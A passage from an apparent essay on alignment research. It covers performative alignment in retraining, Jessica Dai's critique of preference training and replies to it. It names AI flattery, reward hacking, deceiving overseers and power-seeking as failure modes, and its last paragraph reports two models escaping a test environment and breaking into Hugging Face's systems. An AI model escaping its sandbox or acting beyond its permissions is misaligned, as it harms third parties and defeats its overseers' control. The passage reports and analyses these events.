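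**Performative alignment** is something else again. Dong and Ratliff (2021), in *Which Echo Chamber?*, use it for a condition under which retraining in small steps leads to a model with the lowest performative risk, at least compared with nearby models. Let R(θ₁, θ₂) be the loss of model θ₁ on the data that model θ₂ produces. Write ∇₁R for the rate at which the loss changes with θ₁, and ∇₂R for the rate at which it changes with θ₂, both measured where the two models are the same. Performative alignment requires that

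|∇₂R|² ≤ ⟨−∇₁R, ∇₂R⟩

for every model near the best one. Retraining takes account of ∇₁R and ignores ∇₂R. If a model has a single parameter, the inequality means that the ignored effect is either zero, or works against the other effect and is no larger. Ignoring it then never sends retraining the wrong way.

The crowdfunding site doesn't meet the condition near its best announcement of 1. At 0.9, raising the announcement slightly increases the loss at a rate of 0.3 by making the prediction less accurate, but reduces it at a rate of 0.4 by making the outcome more predictable. The condition would require 0.16 to be at most 0.12. Retraining lowers the announcement to 0.6, even though raising it would reduce the loss.

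If backers reacted less, so that a forecast of q made the true probability 0.4 + 0.2q, the condition would hold everywhere. At 0.7, the two rates would be 0.32 and 0.08. Retraining would end at 0.5, which is also the announcement with the lowest loss. The condition would interest someone who studies oracles because, in this simple setting, when it holds around the best announcement, that announcement is also honest. But Dong and Ratliff write about convergence, and in general a model with low loss may not do what anyone intends.

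Their own example shows how much the condition leaves out. A company hires from two groups of applicants who are equally productive on average. If one group makes up less than 30% of hires, fewer of its members apply next time. One simulation started with a hiring rule unfavourable to this group. After 300 rounds the rule ignored group membership, but by then few members of the group were applying. A fairness researcher would see a serious problem, even though the final rule looks fair and predicts well.

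### Dai's critique of alignment research

The disagreement over what alignment should mean is sharpest in Jessica Dai's essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in the magazine The Gradient in 2023. Dai's background is close to that of the researchers in this history. As an undergraduate at Brown, she worked mainly on algorithmic fairness, according to her ACMI Lab profile. She has since published with Recht and Nika Haghtalab, both at Berkeley, and with Jagadeesan.

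Dai starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of alignment as making AI systems pursue their builders' goals. In practice, she says, those builders are private companies, above all OpenAI and Anthropic. Alignment researchers often define an aligned system as one that tries to do what a given person wants. Dai objects that the person may want something bad, and that people in a divided society want incompatible things.

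She mainly argues that a "financial sidequest" lets companies avoid both difficulties. They train chatbots on judgments about which answer is more helpful, harmless and honest, a process she compares to a focus group. A company that wants to sell a general-purpose chatbot needs only a rough average of what customers like and has little reason to work out how to handle deep disagreement, so alignment research risks becoming product development.

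Dai also argues that this training teaches a chatbot to *sound* good. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name begins with M. One named the student Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both described her as shy and studious. Two answers are only anecdotal evidence, but they illustrate how a model could learn to avoid slurs while keeping the stereotypes.

Finally, Dai looks at accounts of AI catastrophe in which a system seeks power, hacks its reward or deceives its overseers. She argues that each depends on people first deciding to hand over important decisions or resources. Talk of almost unlimited AI capabilities may encourage them to do so by making the systems seem fit for the job.

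The essay's argument is more careful than its title suggests. Dai accepts that the research problems are difficult and that the methods might help with concrete harm, and she does not ask anyone to stop working on alignment. She notes that many people who worry about extinction also distrust the companies' approach. She sets aside research on interpretability, robustness and monitoring, so her argument applies mainly to training chatbots on preferences.

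Safety-oriented researchers can reply that a method can both improve a product and reduce a risk, as better brakes do for cars. Dai agrees that this is possible but doubts that companies will pursue both goals when they conflict. Safety-oriented researchers can also point to flattery, which alignment researchers treat as a failure even though customers may like it. This suggests that alignment work is not always product development, though a company might still decide against fixing flattery if it would lose too many users.

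Dai's description also fits later alignment research less well. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor whose training doesn't reward its effect on people, which rules out training it on the ratings that Dai criticises. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang asked how badly training on ratings can serve people who disagree with one another. Dai co-wrote *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), which connects this kind of training to the theory of collective decisions. She and the researchers she criticises are now partly working on the same problem of whose values count.

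The reply about catastrophe is that people may hand over control long before anyone knows whether it is safe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which responds to Narayanan and Kapoor rather than to Dai, argues that progress on both governance and alignment is urgent. It also speculates that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that is not an argument against the essay. On the safety side, Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) opens with the claim that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". Dai could agree, since she doesn't expect the market to solve it either.

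Some researchers hold both concerns. Nicholas Carlini, who works at Anthropic, gave a talk on the harm that language models cause and wrote it up as *Are LLMs worth it?* He warns his audience that he would benefit financially if the models succeed, and that they should weigh his opinion accordingly. Narayanan and Hoda Heidari, who co-wrote the paper on weak safety regulation, are among the many contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. Roytburg and Miller criticise that report for largely neglecting bias and fairness.

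The incidents of 2026 weaken one part of the sceptical case. In July, OpenAI announced that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Klonick 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). It is now hard to call AI systems that act outside their limits pure speculation, or to say that risk begins only at deployment. Nobody had decided to give the agents access to Hugging Face, although OpenAI had chosen to build and test agents that could break in. The sceptics' argument about companies holds up better. Klonick blames self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which takes the incident more seriously as a warning, reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese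 ones.
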